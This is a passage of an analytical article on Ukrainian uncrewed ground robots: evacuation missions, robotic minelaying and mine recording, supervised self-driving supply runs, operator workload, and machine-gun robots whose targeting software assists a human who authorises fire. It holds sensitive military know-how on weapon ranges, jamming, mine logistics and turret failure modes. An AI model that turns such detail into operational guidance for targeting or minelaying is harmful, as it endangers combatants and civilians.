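The battalion's best-known rescue took seven attempts. A Ukrainian soldier lay severely wounded in a Russian-held settlement, which the battalion has not identified. He had a shattered foot, and aerial drones brought him food and water, according to Soldier magazine's *Robot rescue*. Over the following weeks, the battalion tried six times to reach him with ground robots, four of which belonged to neighboring units. All six robots were destroyed or disabled, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued*.

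The MAUL ground robot set out on the seventh attempt to evacuate a wounded soldier, 33 days after his injury. It hit an antipersonnel mine on the way in but kept going on a damaged wheel. The soldier climbed into its capsule, and the armor protected him when a Russian drone dropped a munition on the robot during the return trip. The mission lasted 5 hours and 58 minutes and covered 64 kilometers, 37 of them on the damaged wheel, according to *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025). The soldier later lost a limb.

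The robot drove 64 kilometers in total on the mission, as the President of Ukraine's *President Awarded State Honors to the Servicemen* (2025) states. The Modern War Institute mistakenly gives that figure as the soldier's distance inside Russian-held territory. A round trip to a point that far away would have been at least 128 kilometers and would have required an average of more than 21 kilometers per hour, but the battalion reported 13.

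Soldier magazine says the man was about 30 kilometers behind Russian lines. If the two legs were equally long, each was 32 kilometers. That leaves only 2 kilometers for the Ukrainian side of the front and any detours, so the 30 kilometers may also be a driving distance. Equal legs would also mean the robot hit the mine about 5 kilometers before it reached him.

The six failed attempts lost robots but apparently no rescuers' lives, since the robots had no crews. Eugene described a case in which people went instead. A Russian drone killed the driver of an M113 armored vehicle on its way to a casualty, and later attempts to reach the same man injured six more soldiers. The battalion could accept making seven attempts because it used robots, and the airdropped food gave it time to make them. An evacuation robot is about as loosely coupled as a supply robot on the way out, but there is much less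 room for failure on the way back, when it carries a patient.

A separate rescue in January 2026 also covered 64 kilometers. The casualty, a soldier of the 53rd Mechanized Brigade, had a gunshot wound, and his brigade made eight failed attempts before the medical battalion joined, according to ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026). Together, the two rescues took 18 attempts. They do not establish a general success rate, because units choose which rescues to publicize.

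### How people make up for missing slack

A patient can also disrupt an evacuation. The Insider reports that a soldier in the 92nd Assault Brigade who was being evacuated by robot pulled a grenade from his kit and held it for part of the journey. The people at the control point could not take it from him, but they kept talking to calm him, and the robot delivered him safely.

The three wounded soldiers who cleaned ice and mud from their robot's camera also helped protect it from Russian drones, according to Gwara Media. Two of them had only minor injuries. Eugene says that many of the casualties waiting in his sector are unconscious most of the time, and a robot carrying one of them would not have this help.

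Fog can block the operators' view as well as the enemy's. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) reports that operators of the 47th Mechanized Brigade used a ground robot to evacuate three wounded men in rain and fog. The brigade considered this favorable weather, but the operators had to steer blind by coordinates. If jamming had also cut off satellite navigation, they would have lost their main way to navigate.

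If a robot carrying a patient breaks down, people nearby may have to save the patient, as a neighboring unit did after a drone hit the medical battalion's robot as it drove away. Militarnyi adds that the damaged robot also came back. Towing robots such as "Mr. Hook" are better suited to recovering robots with cargo than robots with patients, because the driver may need several attempts to latch on while a patient lies in the open. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade has fitted robots with forks that also pick up fallen aerial drones. Wrecks provide spare parts, which add to the unit's slack.

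Other substitutes are still rare. In October 2026, drones and dense minefields ruled out ground robots for a wounded infantryman, so the 92nd's robot company arranged its first evacuation by air. Militarnyi's *First Evacuation by Hexacopter* (2026) reports that specialists had tested the six-rotor aircraft beforehand to keep it from swaying or rolling over. A hexacopter avoids mines, but it falls if it loses power with a patient aboard. In another rescue, a large drone dropped an electric bike to a surrounded soldier about a mile behind Russian lines, according to The War Zone's *Drone-Dropped Electric Bikes Save Ukrainian Soldier Trapped Behind Enemy Lines*; this method works only for someone who can ride.

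### Mines that stay behind

A minelaying robot carries mines to a chosen place, releases them and returns for more. Until it releases them, the job is much like a supply run with dangerous cargo, and the crew can wait, change the route or send another robot. After that, nobody controls the mines, and stopping the robot has no effect on them. An ordinary pressure mine can be set off by a Ukrainian ambulance as well as by a Russian truck.

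Maksym Vasylchenko, whose company makes the Termit, told The Insider that one Termit laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before a barrage of FPV drones destroyed it. A standard Soviet-designed anti-tank mine weighs about 10 kilograms, so a robot carrying 200 kilograms could take 20 mines at a time and would need at least 75 trips to lay that many. Even with the 15-mission lifespan once reported around Kupiansk, only about one robot in 180 would survive 75 trips. The claim is more plausible if this Termit worked on short or well-protected routes. Vasylchenko also has an interest in making the Termit sound durable.

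If crews misplaced or failed to record 1 percent of those mines, 15 would be missing from the map. A consistent error in a robot's satellite receiver could be much worse, because every position taken from that receiver would be wrong. A dropped link could also leave the crew unsure whether the last mine had left the rack.

Such an error may cause no harm for months, so the intervention window can be very long, but people can use it only if they know something is wrong. The planners of the two-man MAUL evacuation relied on mine locations marked in the army's Delta software. A missing entry could lead a different crew to send an armored ambulance over a mine long after the robot that laid it had gone.

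Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires armies to record where they lay mines. Ukrainian crews do not seem to have made public how they record mines laid by robots. An aerial drone could film each mine as the robot releases it, and the crew could check the position against trees and buildings before entering it in Delta. If they noticed a mistake immediately, they could warn other units and close the road.

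Removing the mine is harder. The Modern War Institute says that the Zmiy, a Ukrainian demining robot that costs about $20,000, can clear 7,000 square meters a day. If it could clear anti-tank mines at that rate, the time needed would depend on the area it had to search, and therefore on how well the mine's location was recorded.

| Record of the mine's position | Area to search | Time at 7,000 m² a day |
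|---|---|---|
| Accurate to within 5 meters | 79 m² | About 1 percent of a day |
| Accurate to within 50 meters | 7,850 m² | Just over a day |
| None, somewhere on a 20-kilometer road 5 meters wide | 100,000 m² | About two weeks |

In the kill zone, the demining robot would also be in danger while it searched. At the hourly risk assumed earlier, it would have a 24 percent chance of surviving eight hours in the open. Crews may have to leave the mine in place and avoid the road, so they would have one fewer route for supply and evacuation.

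### The three tasks compared

| | Supply | Evacuation | Minelaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Stopped, with the load intact | Patient under cover before loading or with medics afterward; none on the road | Stopped with the mines still aboard; a laid mine has no safe state until someone removes or disarms it |
| Substitutes | Another robot or route, aerial drones, soldiers on foot | Another robot, a neighboring unit, occasionally an aircraft | Another robot or engineers can lay mines; closing the road can limit the harm from a misplaced one |
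| Intervention window | Hours to days, depending on the position's stocks | Sometimes days before loading; perhaps 10 to 15 minutes after a Russian drone spots the loaded robot | Seconds before release; minutes to years afterward, if someone knows about the error |
| Worst likely error | A position runs out of water, food or ammunition | The robot strands a patient within reach of drones | An unrecorded mine kills friendly soldiers or civilians |

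## Robots that drive themselves part of the way

A robot carrying a wounded soldier, or one that has lost its link within a jammer's range, is often in more danger standing still than moving. If software could drive it, the robot could keep going without its operator. In October 2026 the Lava regiment, an uncrewed-systems unit in the National Guard's Khartiia corps, reported that software had driven a supply robot along most of a 20-kilometer route in the Kharkiv sector. Another robot had already mapped the route, so the software did not have to find its way across unknown ground.

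### Driving on a scanned route

A special ground robot scans the route with a lidar before the main robot sets out, according to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ самостійно пройшов 93% маршруту завдовжки 20 км* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian news reports. A lidar is a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a pulse that comes back after 67 nanoseconds has traveled 20 meters and hit something 10 meters away. Thousands of these measurements in different directions produce a point cloud, a set of points in space that traces the ground, trees and walls around the robot.

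Software then joins the scans into a 3D model. Each scan overlaps the one before it, so the software can line up the same wall or tree trunk in both and calculate how far the robot moved between them.

The second robot, which carries the cargo, has to locate itself on the stored model. Counting wheel turns can give the wrong distance because wheels and tracks slip in mud, and an error of 1 percent adds up to 200 meters over 20 kilometers. A heading error of one degree would take the robot 1.7 meters off course after 100 meters, which may be enough to put it in a ditch. The robot can correct such errors before they grow by comparing its surroundings with the model.

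The Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision presented a navigation module for ground robots on October 5, 2026. *Farsight Vision unveils navigation module for UGVs* (Sudolsky, 2026) describes a laser sensor that works with the company's mapping platform. According to *Farsight Vision представляє новий навігаційний модуль, що дозволяє НРК орієнтуватися на місцевості* (Сергієнко, 2026), the module builds a point cloud as the robot moves and combines it with stored 3D data, so it needs no GPS signal. Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation would therefore not affect the position it calculates. InternetUA names Farsight Vision and the German company Apex.AI as suppliers for the Lava mission, so the mission may have used this module or an earlier version of it.

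A map shows where the road was on the day of the scan. The robot uses its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles as they are now, and its software controls the steering. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that the Lava operator can also adjust the route and set the speed for each section. This is supervised autonomy as long as the link works.

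If the software cannot find a way forward, an operator takes over and drives by video until the route is clear again. It is safest for the robot to stop before it alerts the operator. An operator who has been doing something else might need ten seconds to understand the video, and a robot that kept moving at 10 kilometers per hour would cover 28 meters in that time.

A robot mapping a 20-kilometer route at 10 kilometers per hour spends two hours in the open. At the hourly risk assumed earlier, the crew has a 30 percent chance of losing it during the scan, so mapping a route for a single delivery would make little sense. The map becomes more useful with each later trip, but repeated trips also make the path easier for FPV pilots to watch. An aerial drone could do some of the scanning at less risk, though it would see less of the ground under trees.

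### The Lava regiment's supply run

The software drove 18.6 kilometers (93 percent) of the Lava route, and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometers. The operator took over in front of dense vegetation, according to InternetUA. At a steady 10 kilometers per hour, the whole route would take two hours, including 8.4 minutes of driving by the operator.

Some later reports left out the operator. *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*, published by UNITED24 Media on November 29, reports that the robot covered nearly 20 kilometers "without human intervention", although the regiment's own figures had been public for a month. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that it covered almost 20 kilometers with no one steering. LB.ua was more careful in October, reporting almost 20 kilometers without the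 operator's direct control. That is accurate, since 18.6 kilometers is almost 20 and the wording, unlike "without human intervention", allows for an operator who sets speeds and changes the route.

Vegetation is hard for this kind of software because a laser pulse bounces off grass and thin branches much as it does off a log, so a bush that the robot could push through may look like a wall. Leaves also move in the wind and grow between the scan and the mission, which makes the scene match the stored model less closely.

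Trees also interfere with the control link, as they did at the exercise in Latvia. A robot driving itself is therefore likely to need its operator in the places where the operator has the most trouble reaching it. A single thicket can disable both the software and the link meant to back it up. The Lava operator did manage to take over, so the link worked in at least that case.

All these accounts go back to the regiment and describe one mission. h.ua calls it the first successful one, so an unknown number of earlier attempts may have failed. A single success would be unsurprising even if the system failed half the time.

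### How much of a typical route software can drive

Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said in October that autonomous ground systems were ready for real combat conditions, according to h.ua. A month later, he told Radio Svoboda that they could handle only 20 to 30 percent of typical routes on average because of difficult terrain and barriers, according to InternetUA's summary of the interview.

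That percentage could be a share of distance, meaning that software can drive about a quarter of the way on an ordinary route and a person has to drive the rest. It could also be a share of routes, meaning that software can handle about one route in four much as it did the Lava route, and the others need a driver throughout. The summary's phrase "on average" fits distance better, because a simple count of suitable routes would not need averaging, but it is not enough evidence to settle the question.

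Whether Kopach's figure is a share of distance or a share of routes makes little difference for the army as a whole. At 25 percent, the middle of the range, people drive 75 percent of all kilometers if the figure is a share of distance. If it is a share of routes, all routes are equally long, and software drives 93 percent of each suitable one, then software drives about 23 percent of the total (0.25 × 0.93) and people drive 77 percent.

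For a single crew, though, it matters whether the figure measures routes or distance. If it measures routes, a brigade with a suitable road could already let software do nearly all the driving on it. If it measures distance, the Lava route was unusually easy, and most crews would have to take over repeatedly on every trip.

Software that drives only a quarter of the way is still useful. At October's pace of about a thousand missions a day, with an average sortie of 4.9 hours, remote driving takes about 4,900 operator-hours a day. Cutting that by a quarter would save about 1,225 hours a day, which could give exhausted crews like the 57th Brigade's more time to rest.

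Kopach's range is compatible with the estimate by Ark Robotics' chief executive that at most 1 percent of systems in combat are truly autonomous. That estimate covers all kinds of systems already in use, including aerial drones, and applies a strict standard, while Kopach was estimating what driving software could do if a robot had it. Few robots have such software. The Lava run was one of the 31,398 missions Ukrainian ground robots completed that month, or about 0.003 percent, although other units may have used self-driving software without publicizing it.

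Ukrainian officials do not expect this to change quickly. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense Ministry's AI center, said in April 2026 that fully integrating AI across the battlefield might take several more years (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *The AP Interview*). In June he told LB.ua (2026) that the question was not how to reach 100 percent autonomy. The Lava regiment's system fits that view, since its designers expect a person to take over where the software fails. CSIS likewise described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and found that partial autonomy had advanced furthest in aerial systems.

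### A 17-hour route with the AI Kit

Tencore, which makes the Termit, has its own self-driving system, the AI Kit. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports that robots of the Achilles brigade used it on a route that took 17 hours. Tencore calls this the world's first operation of its kind. But in an interview published on November 11, the company had said that its first combat mission with the system, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first, and it did not name a unit.

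If the summer mission happened as Tencore says, it came before the Lava regiment's. UNITED24 Media calls the Lava run the world's first "reported" autonomous combat mission, which could still be true, because the regiment announced it two weeks before Tencore's interview appeared. But none of these claims means much without an agreed standard for how much a robot must drive itself for a mission to count as autonomous. Under a loose enough standard, a robot that drove itself for 100 meters after losing its link would qualify.

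The Achilles mission lasted 17 hours. At a steady 10 kilometers per hour, a robot would travel 170 kilometers in that time, several times the length of an ordinary supply route. The robots must have moved very slowly, stopped for long periods or made more than one trip. At the hourly risk assumed earlier, a robot would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving 17 hours in the open, so these robots probably spent much of the time under cover or in a quieter area.

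Seventeen hours is also a long time for anyone to steer by video. People would have spent about 1.2 hours at the controls if they had to drive 7 percent of the time, and nearly 13 hours if they had to drive 75 percent of the time. Either is possible, so we can't judge from the duration alone whether Tencore's software performs better than the Lava regiment's.

### One operator for several robots

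Kopach told Militarnyi that the system turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher who steps in only when necessary. He ultimately wants one person to supervise several vehicles. InternetUA adds that the group might include combat robots as well as supply robots, though software that drives a robot does not necessarily choose its targets.

The number of robots one person could supervise depends on how often each needs help. If each robot needs a person for a share *f* of its driving time, *n* robots need *n* × *f* operators, so one operator can supervise at most 1/*f* robots.

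| Share of time each robot needs a person | 1/*f* | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14.3 | 14 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1 |

The 7 percent from the Lava mission is a share of the distance, used here as a share of the time. But people probably drive more slowly through dense vegetation than software drives along an open road. If the operator drove the 1.4 kilometers at 3 kilometers per hour and the software drove the rest at 10, the operator would have driven for 28 of about 140 minutes, or 20 percent of the time. The limit would then fall from 14 robots per operator to five. If Kopach's estimate refers to distance, people drive 70 to 80 percent of a typical route, and each robot still needs its own operator.

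Even 14 robots would be possible only with careful timing. If they all drive the Lava route at 10 kilometers per hour, evenly spaced, with new ones setting out as others arrive, a robot reaches the vegetation every 8 minutes and 34 seconds. Each needs the operator for 8 minutes and 24 seconds, which leaves ten seconds before the next one arrives. If one robot takes a minute longer than planned, the next has to wait, and the delay shrinks by only ten seconds with each robot, so it takes about six robots to clear.

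This arrangement fits Perrow's signs of tight coupling well, because the order is fixed, there is hardly any slack and each delay affects the next robot. With a driver for each robot, the same 14 deliveries would have been almost independent. The robots are the same, but because they share an operator, trouble with one can affect the others.

Robots on separate routes would need help at unpredictable times. If each needs a person 7 percent of the time, independently of the others, their requests would overlap as follows.

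| Robots per operator | Share of time when two or more need help |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 14 | 26% |

Units could reduce the overlap by pooling their operators. If three people shared 14 robots, more than three robots would need help at once only 1.4 percent of the time. That would be nearly five robots per person, with no more overload than one person working alone would have with three robots.

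Supervising several robots at once also frees fewer people than the formula implies. In a crew like the 92nd Assault Brigade's, software might do most of the driver's and navigator's work, but each robot on its own route would still need an escorting quadcopter and someone to bring it to the starting point.

### When every robot needs help at once

All these calculations assume that robots run into trouble independently of one another. In the kill zone, their troubles are often linked. If Russian drones attack a road or a jammer covers it, every robot there may need a person at the same moment. The share *f* then rises to 100 percent, and one operator can again handle only one robot.

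If 14 robots stop during an attack and the operator spends 8.4 minutes getting each one clear, the last robot waits an hour and 49 minutes. At the hourly risk assumed earlier, it has a 28 percent chance of being lost while it waits, and the crew would lose about two of the 14 before the operator got to them. True losses would probably be higher, because that risk is an average over a whole crossing and these robots would be standing still under attack. One operator could get one robot clear, and perhaps start on a second, in the 10 to 15 minutes before an FPV drone might arrive.

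While jamming blocks the link, 14 drivers could do no more for 14 robots than one dispatcher could. When the link comes back, the drivers could start all the robots moving again at once, but the dispatcher would have to check each robot's position, study its video and move it before turning to the next.

A unit can prepare for this by keeping more operators on duty than it needs on an ordinary night, or by limiting the number of robots on a road to what its operators can rescue. Both options reduce the savings that made shared supervision attractive. An army short of soldiers will be tempted to keep only enough operators for an ordinary night, especially if the software works well for several weeks.

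The operator may also miss an error because the robot doesn't alert them to it. A program that detects a thicket in its way can stop, but one that mistakes a snow-filled crater for level ground keeps driving, and the operator has only a few seconds to notice. An operator watching one robot might just manage this, but one supervising 14 would probably be looking at another video feed. Scharre's inattentive driver with an emergency steering wheel has a similar problem, but has only one vehicle to watch.

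### Less reliance on the link, more on the map

Software makes a robot less dependent on its link. On a mapped road, it could drive a robot across the 5-kilometer circle of a jammer like Volna Kupol Garant in half an hour. At the hourly risk assumed earlier, the robot would have about a 9 percent chance of being destroyed on the way, compared with 66 percent if it waited six hours for the link to return.

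The robot still needs the link at the places its software cannot handle. If the Lava robot had lost contact on open ground, it could have driven on as far as the vegetation, but then it would have had to wait for its operator. Crews could put a radio relay near each difficult stretch, since the map shows most of them in advance. A relay covering 1.4 kilometers is much easier to provide than a reliable link along all 20.

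But the map is a new weak point, because shelling can make it wrong within minutes of the scan. Suppose each kilometer has a 2 percent chance per day of changing so much that the operator has to drive it. The 1.4 kilometers of vegetation need an operator anyway, so this chance matters only for the other 18.6.

| Age of the map | Chance that software can still drive all 18.6 km | Average distance the operator drives | Robots per operator |
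|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 1.4 km | 14 |
| 1 day | 69% | 1.8 km | 11 |
| 3 days | 32% | 2.5 km | 8 |
| 7 days | 7% | 3.9 km | 5 |

The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, and a heavily shelled road could change much faster. The robots could slow the decline if each one carries a laser sensor and returns, because the crew can then use its measurements to update the map for the next trip. But a robot that falls into a new crater may not be able to report it.

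The robot's cameras can pick up new craters, wrecks and fallen trees, but its sensors may not detect a buried mine. The scanning robot's safe passage is fairly good evidence that there was no mine under its tracks that day. However, Russian drones can lay more overnight, and Kopach names denser mining as one reason for the robots' shorter lives in *Від 15 місій до 3–4*. A robot that follows the mapped path precisely would drive onto a mine laid there after the scan. The MAUL operator who steered around every stone and bottle was looking for this kind of danger, whereas software that looks for things large enough to block a robot might ignore a bottle.

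According to UNITED24 Media, the Lava regiment expects that operators will watch for mines and FPV drones once they no longer have to steer. InternetUA also mentions enemy ambushes. Freeing the operator to watch helps only while the video link works. If the link fails, the software can keep driving, but nobody is watching for mines or other threats.

Bad weather creates a similar conflict. Crews often welcome it for evacuations because robots are safer from drones then, but it may also be when the software is least able to drive. Fog scatters laser light and hides the road from cameras, while snow changes the shape of the ground that the robot matches to its map.

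The regiment plans to use the system for evacuations next, and Kopach expects this to allow more trips, according to h.ua. The long wait for a robot would often leave time to scan the route first. If a crew scanned it at once and then waited a week for better conditions, the map would be a week old. Scanning again just before the rescue would be better, though a second robot on the road might alert Russian drone crews. On the way back, an operator who is not steering could talk to the patient and listen for signs of trouble. The crew of the overheated MAUL capsule had to do that while also choosing how fast to drive.

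### The same flaw in many robots

An error in a shared map can affect every robot that uses it. If someone aligns the map 3 meters too far to the left, every robot may try to drive 3 meters to the left of the road. The robots should be able to correct this with their cameras where the road has clear edges, but a snow-covered field may have no visible features to correct it with.

A flaw in the driving software can spread even further, because units on different roads may use the same program. Suppose 14 human drivers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrecking their robot on a given night. The unit loses an average of 0.7 robots a night and will practically never lose all 14 at once. Now suppose one program drives all 14 robots, and it misreads the road and wrecks them all in a certain kind of frost that occurs on 5 percent of nights. The average loss is still 0.7 robots a night,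 but the unit now loses all 14 together on about one night in 20.

A position that gets 90 percent of its supplies by robot could cope with steady losses much more easily than with a sudden one. Its commander would get no warning of a sudden loss from the average loss rate or from several weeks of successful missions in mild weather.

Slow movement again gives people some time to act. Fourteen robots spaced evenly along the Lava route would be about 1.4 kilometers apart. If the first drove into a ditch, the operator would have more than eight minutes to halt the second before it reached the same place, provided the link worked and the operator had noticed. Without a link, the second and third robots would probably make the same mistake. Crews could guard against this by sending one robot well ahead and letting the others continue past a certain point only after the first had signaled that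 it was through.

Units can also stagger software updates across their robots. InternetUA reports that the Lava regiment plans to test similar products from Ukrainian companies. If the regiment used two of them, a flaw in one program would be less likely to stop the whole fleet, but an error in a map shared by both could still misdirect every robot on the road.

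## Armed robots and the decision to fire

An armed robot can be tightly coupled when it fires even if it is loosely coupled when it drives. If a slow robot drives into a ditch, its operator may have minutes to stop the next one. But a bullet from a robot's machine gun covers a kilometer in less than two seconds, and nobody can stop it once it is fired.

Few ground robots carry guns so far. Roman Tkachenko, a co-founder of Tencore, told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used "a very small number" of the company's robots in combat, though combat missions were increasing every month. By January 2026, three Ukrainian companies were producing more than 100 combat robots a month, according to NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives*.

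### The steps of an attack

| Step | Who or what usually does it on a machine-gun robot |
|---|---|
| Move to a firing position | A remote driver, sometimes with help from navigation software |
| Detect movement or heat | Aerial drone crews, or software that scans the gun's sector |
| Identify the target as an enemy | A person, sometimes with a suggestion from software |
| Aim | Software calculates the angle and follows the target |
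| Authorize the shot | A person |
| Fire | An electric trigger, on the operator's command |

Mykola Zinkevych (callsign Makar) commands NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's armed-robot unit. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), he says that an operator gives the turret a sector to patrol. When the turret picks up a moving object or a heat source, it starts tracking it and alerts the operator. Software adjusts for distance, wind, ammunition and the target's movement.

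DevDroid, the Ukrainian company behind several of these robots, says its daytime camera can detect soldiers at up to 1,000 meters and its thermal camera at 600 to 700. In *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*, Litnarovych describes one mode that reacts to any movement and another that looks for people. Detecting a person does not show which side they are on, so the operator still has to work that out from the video and the crew's knowledge of the area.

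Because the turret keeps watch, one operator can cover three or four sectors. But two alerts may arrive together, and each target may be visible for only a few seconds. The operator also needs a gunner's skills. In *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025), Makar says it is harder to train someone to fire a software-heavy turret than to train an ordinary machine gunner.

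### Who authorizes fire

Ukrainska Pravda reports that a human controls the firing to avoid hitting friendly troops. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), Ukrainian officials insist that people will remain part of the decision. Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* describes the goal as a system that automates most of the process but has a person make the final decision to move, fire or detonate.

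CSIS also found that people decided whether to engage, but noted that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy. Human control therefore seems to rest largely on military practice, which commanders can change more easily than a law.

Descriptions of the software are sometimes inconsistent. Khomenko writes in *Ukraine’s Machine-Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault—and Wins* that the Droid TW-7.62 can autonomously detect, track and engage targets. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* lists detection, acquisition and tracking for the same model. "Engage" may be loose wording for aiming, but it could also mean that the robot can fire by itself.

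Grenade launchers are a harder case. Makar says that an operator can mark the edges of a wood, and that the turret then fires "independently" on any infantry moving inside, sweeping the area in a zigzag. The zigzag suggests that the software spreads grenades over the area the operator marked instead of aiming at individual soldiers. He does not say whether the operator has to give another command once infantry appear. If no further command is needed, a Ukrainian patrol that entered the wood after it was marked would be in danger.

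The grenade operator cannot see the target directly, so the turret calculates its aim using compasses, gyroscopes and GPS antennas. A compass error of one degree would move the impact point 17 meters at a range of 1 kilometer. If jamming cuts off GPS, the system switches to other ways of finding its position. An undetected false GPS position could shift every grenade in the same direction.

The account in Ukrainska Pravda does not explain what a gun does when its link drops. If every burst needs a command, the gun should stop firing. That protects anyone in front of it but may leave the soldiers behind it undefended.

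What happens when the link fails also depends on how the trigger is designed. If the gun fires only while fresh commands keep arriving, it will stop almost as soon as the link fails. But if the operator sends one command to start and another to stop, and the link fails after the first, the gun could keep firing until it is empty. A heavy machine gun with 300 rounds, firing about 500 a minute, would take about 36 seconds to empty.

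### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The best-known armed robot is a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked machine with an American M2 Browning heavy machine gun. Makar's soldiers used it for 45 days in 2025 to guard a village intersection through which Russian troops regularly tried to attack. Aerial drone crews watched the area and reported movement. Once they confirmed a threat, the robot's operator, about 10 kilometers away, opened fire. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps told Washington Technology that no Russians broke through and no Ukrainians died.

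The accounts disagree about how continuous this duty was. The Insider says that operators sent the robot out every morning and brought it back in the evening, which could have left the crossroads without a gun all night. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*, Makar says that it covered several positions at a command post's request and left every two days for maintenance. Each service took four hours at first, which would mean the robot was away about 8 percent of the time. After the unit bought spare batteries, each service took two hours.

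The mission's date is also uncertain. Business Insider places it in December, but Washington Technology's date of summer 2025 is more likely. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), Makar says the mission came before a robotic assault that The Insider dates to that summer.

The aerial drones gave the operator slack by warning of an attack before it reached the crossroads, but there was little slack if the gun failed. Ukrainska Pravda explains that a jammed round disables an armed robot unless someone is nearby to clear it, although engineers have begun to fit remote reloading systems. No soldiers were at the position to clear a jam, and a replacement robot from the maintenance crew's shelter, about 4 kilometers behind the front, would have taken about 24 minutes to arrive at 10 kilometers per hour.

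Crews also have to hide a robot that waits in one place. Ukrainska Pravda reports that they will soon lose it unless they dig it in. In autumn 2025, a Ukrainian drone crew found a Russian Kuryer armed with a grenade launcher on flat ground near Pokrovsk, and Ukrainian drones destroyed it, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025).

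### An ambush in fog

The 5th Assault Brigade used another Droid TW 12.7 to ambush an MT-LB, a lightly armored carrier. NV gives the date as December 10, 2025, although the Lowy Institute says November. The Russians had chosen a foggy day, when drones could see little. The robot waited by the road while its operator sat more than a kilometer away. When the MT-LB appeared on the screen, the operator fired and killed the driver, and the vehicle hit a tree. Aerial footage later showed six or seven bodies around the wreck.

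If the carrier was moving at 30 kilometers per hour and came out of the fog 100 meters away, the operator had 12 seconds before it reached the robot. Both armies use MT-LBs, so the operator could not tell whose it was from its shape alone. But Ukrainian forces already had intelligence on the Russians' planned route, according to The Insider. People had therefore done most of the identification before the vehicle appeared, and the operator had only a final check to make. A Ukrainian MT-LB that had taken the wrong road in the fog might have looked much the same on the screen.

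Operators sometimes have to keep deciding whether to fire after the first shot. NV describes a case from Ukraine's Security Service in which an operator identified three Russian soldiers on a road and killed one immediately. Machine-gun fire then pinned down another for half an hour until an FPV drone killed him. During that half hour, the person controlling the gun could have responded if the man had tried to surrender.

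### Surrendering to a robot

In April 2026, Ukrainian media reported that a robot with a machine gun had fired on a building in Ternuvate, a village on the border between the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions. Russian assault troops were sheltering inside. The Insider reported that they came out with their hands up and lay down in front of the robot, but not who controlled the gun or how soon the firing stopped. An operator in that position has to recognize on a screen that people who were legitimate targets a moment earlier have surrendered.

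A video DevDroid released in January shows a similar surrender, which the Lowy Institute places near Lyman. Three Russians, one apparently covered in blood, approached a Droid TW-7.62 one at a time, took off their equipment and lay face down, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the robot autonomous, while the Lowy Institute calls it remotely piloted. The Lowy Institute's description better fits how DevDroid's turrets work.

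Soldiers may not know they are facing a robot. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian instructor with the callsign Mengel says some Russians heard a machine gun nearby and surrendered without knowing what was firing it.

A robot's operator can have more time to accept a surrender than an infantryman would. A soldier who pretends to surrender may open fire or set off a grenade, as has happened in Ukraine. Fedorishin, a robot developer quoted by Charter 97 (2026), points out that if a robot approaches instead, the worst outcome is a destroyed machine. An infantryman may have a second or two to decide whether a moving hand is a threat, while the operator can wait or give instructions through a speaker, which some robots carry. A Droid TW 12.7 costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot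 equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, and a commander can risk that sum to avoid shooting a surrendering soldier.

### The landing on Kinburn Spit

On July 13, 2026, Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade announced that it had landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a strip of land at the mouth of the Dnipro that Russia occupied in 2022. *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* (Newdick, 2026) describes the brigade's video, in which a drone boat runs onto the beach and lowers a ramp, and a wheeled robot drives off and fires at something inland.

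The robot carried a Wolly 7.62 weapon station with a range of up to 1,000 meters. The software helps the operator find targets, and the operator fires remotely, according to eWeek's *Ukraine Deploys Machine Gun Robot From Sea Drone on Russian-Held Shore* (2026). The AI in this "robotic assault" therefore helped with the early steps of the attack, but a person still authorized it.

The brigade did not disclose the objective or the result, and it is unclear whether anyone recovered the robot. Russian troops may already have left, since the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, had reported their withdrawal in June. Newdick therefore suggests that the landing may have been reconnaissance, a demonstration or both. Axe (2026) dates the landing to June 25 and mentions several boats and robots. Ukrainian forces in the south said that day that the surviving Russians were still evacuating,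 so some could have been nearby if Axe's date is right.

The brigade sent no soldiers ashore, so the gun was unlikely to hit friendly troops. The same software would be much more dangerous at a crossroads with Ukrainian infantry resting behind it.

### What a malfunctioning gun could do

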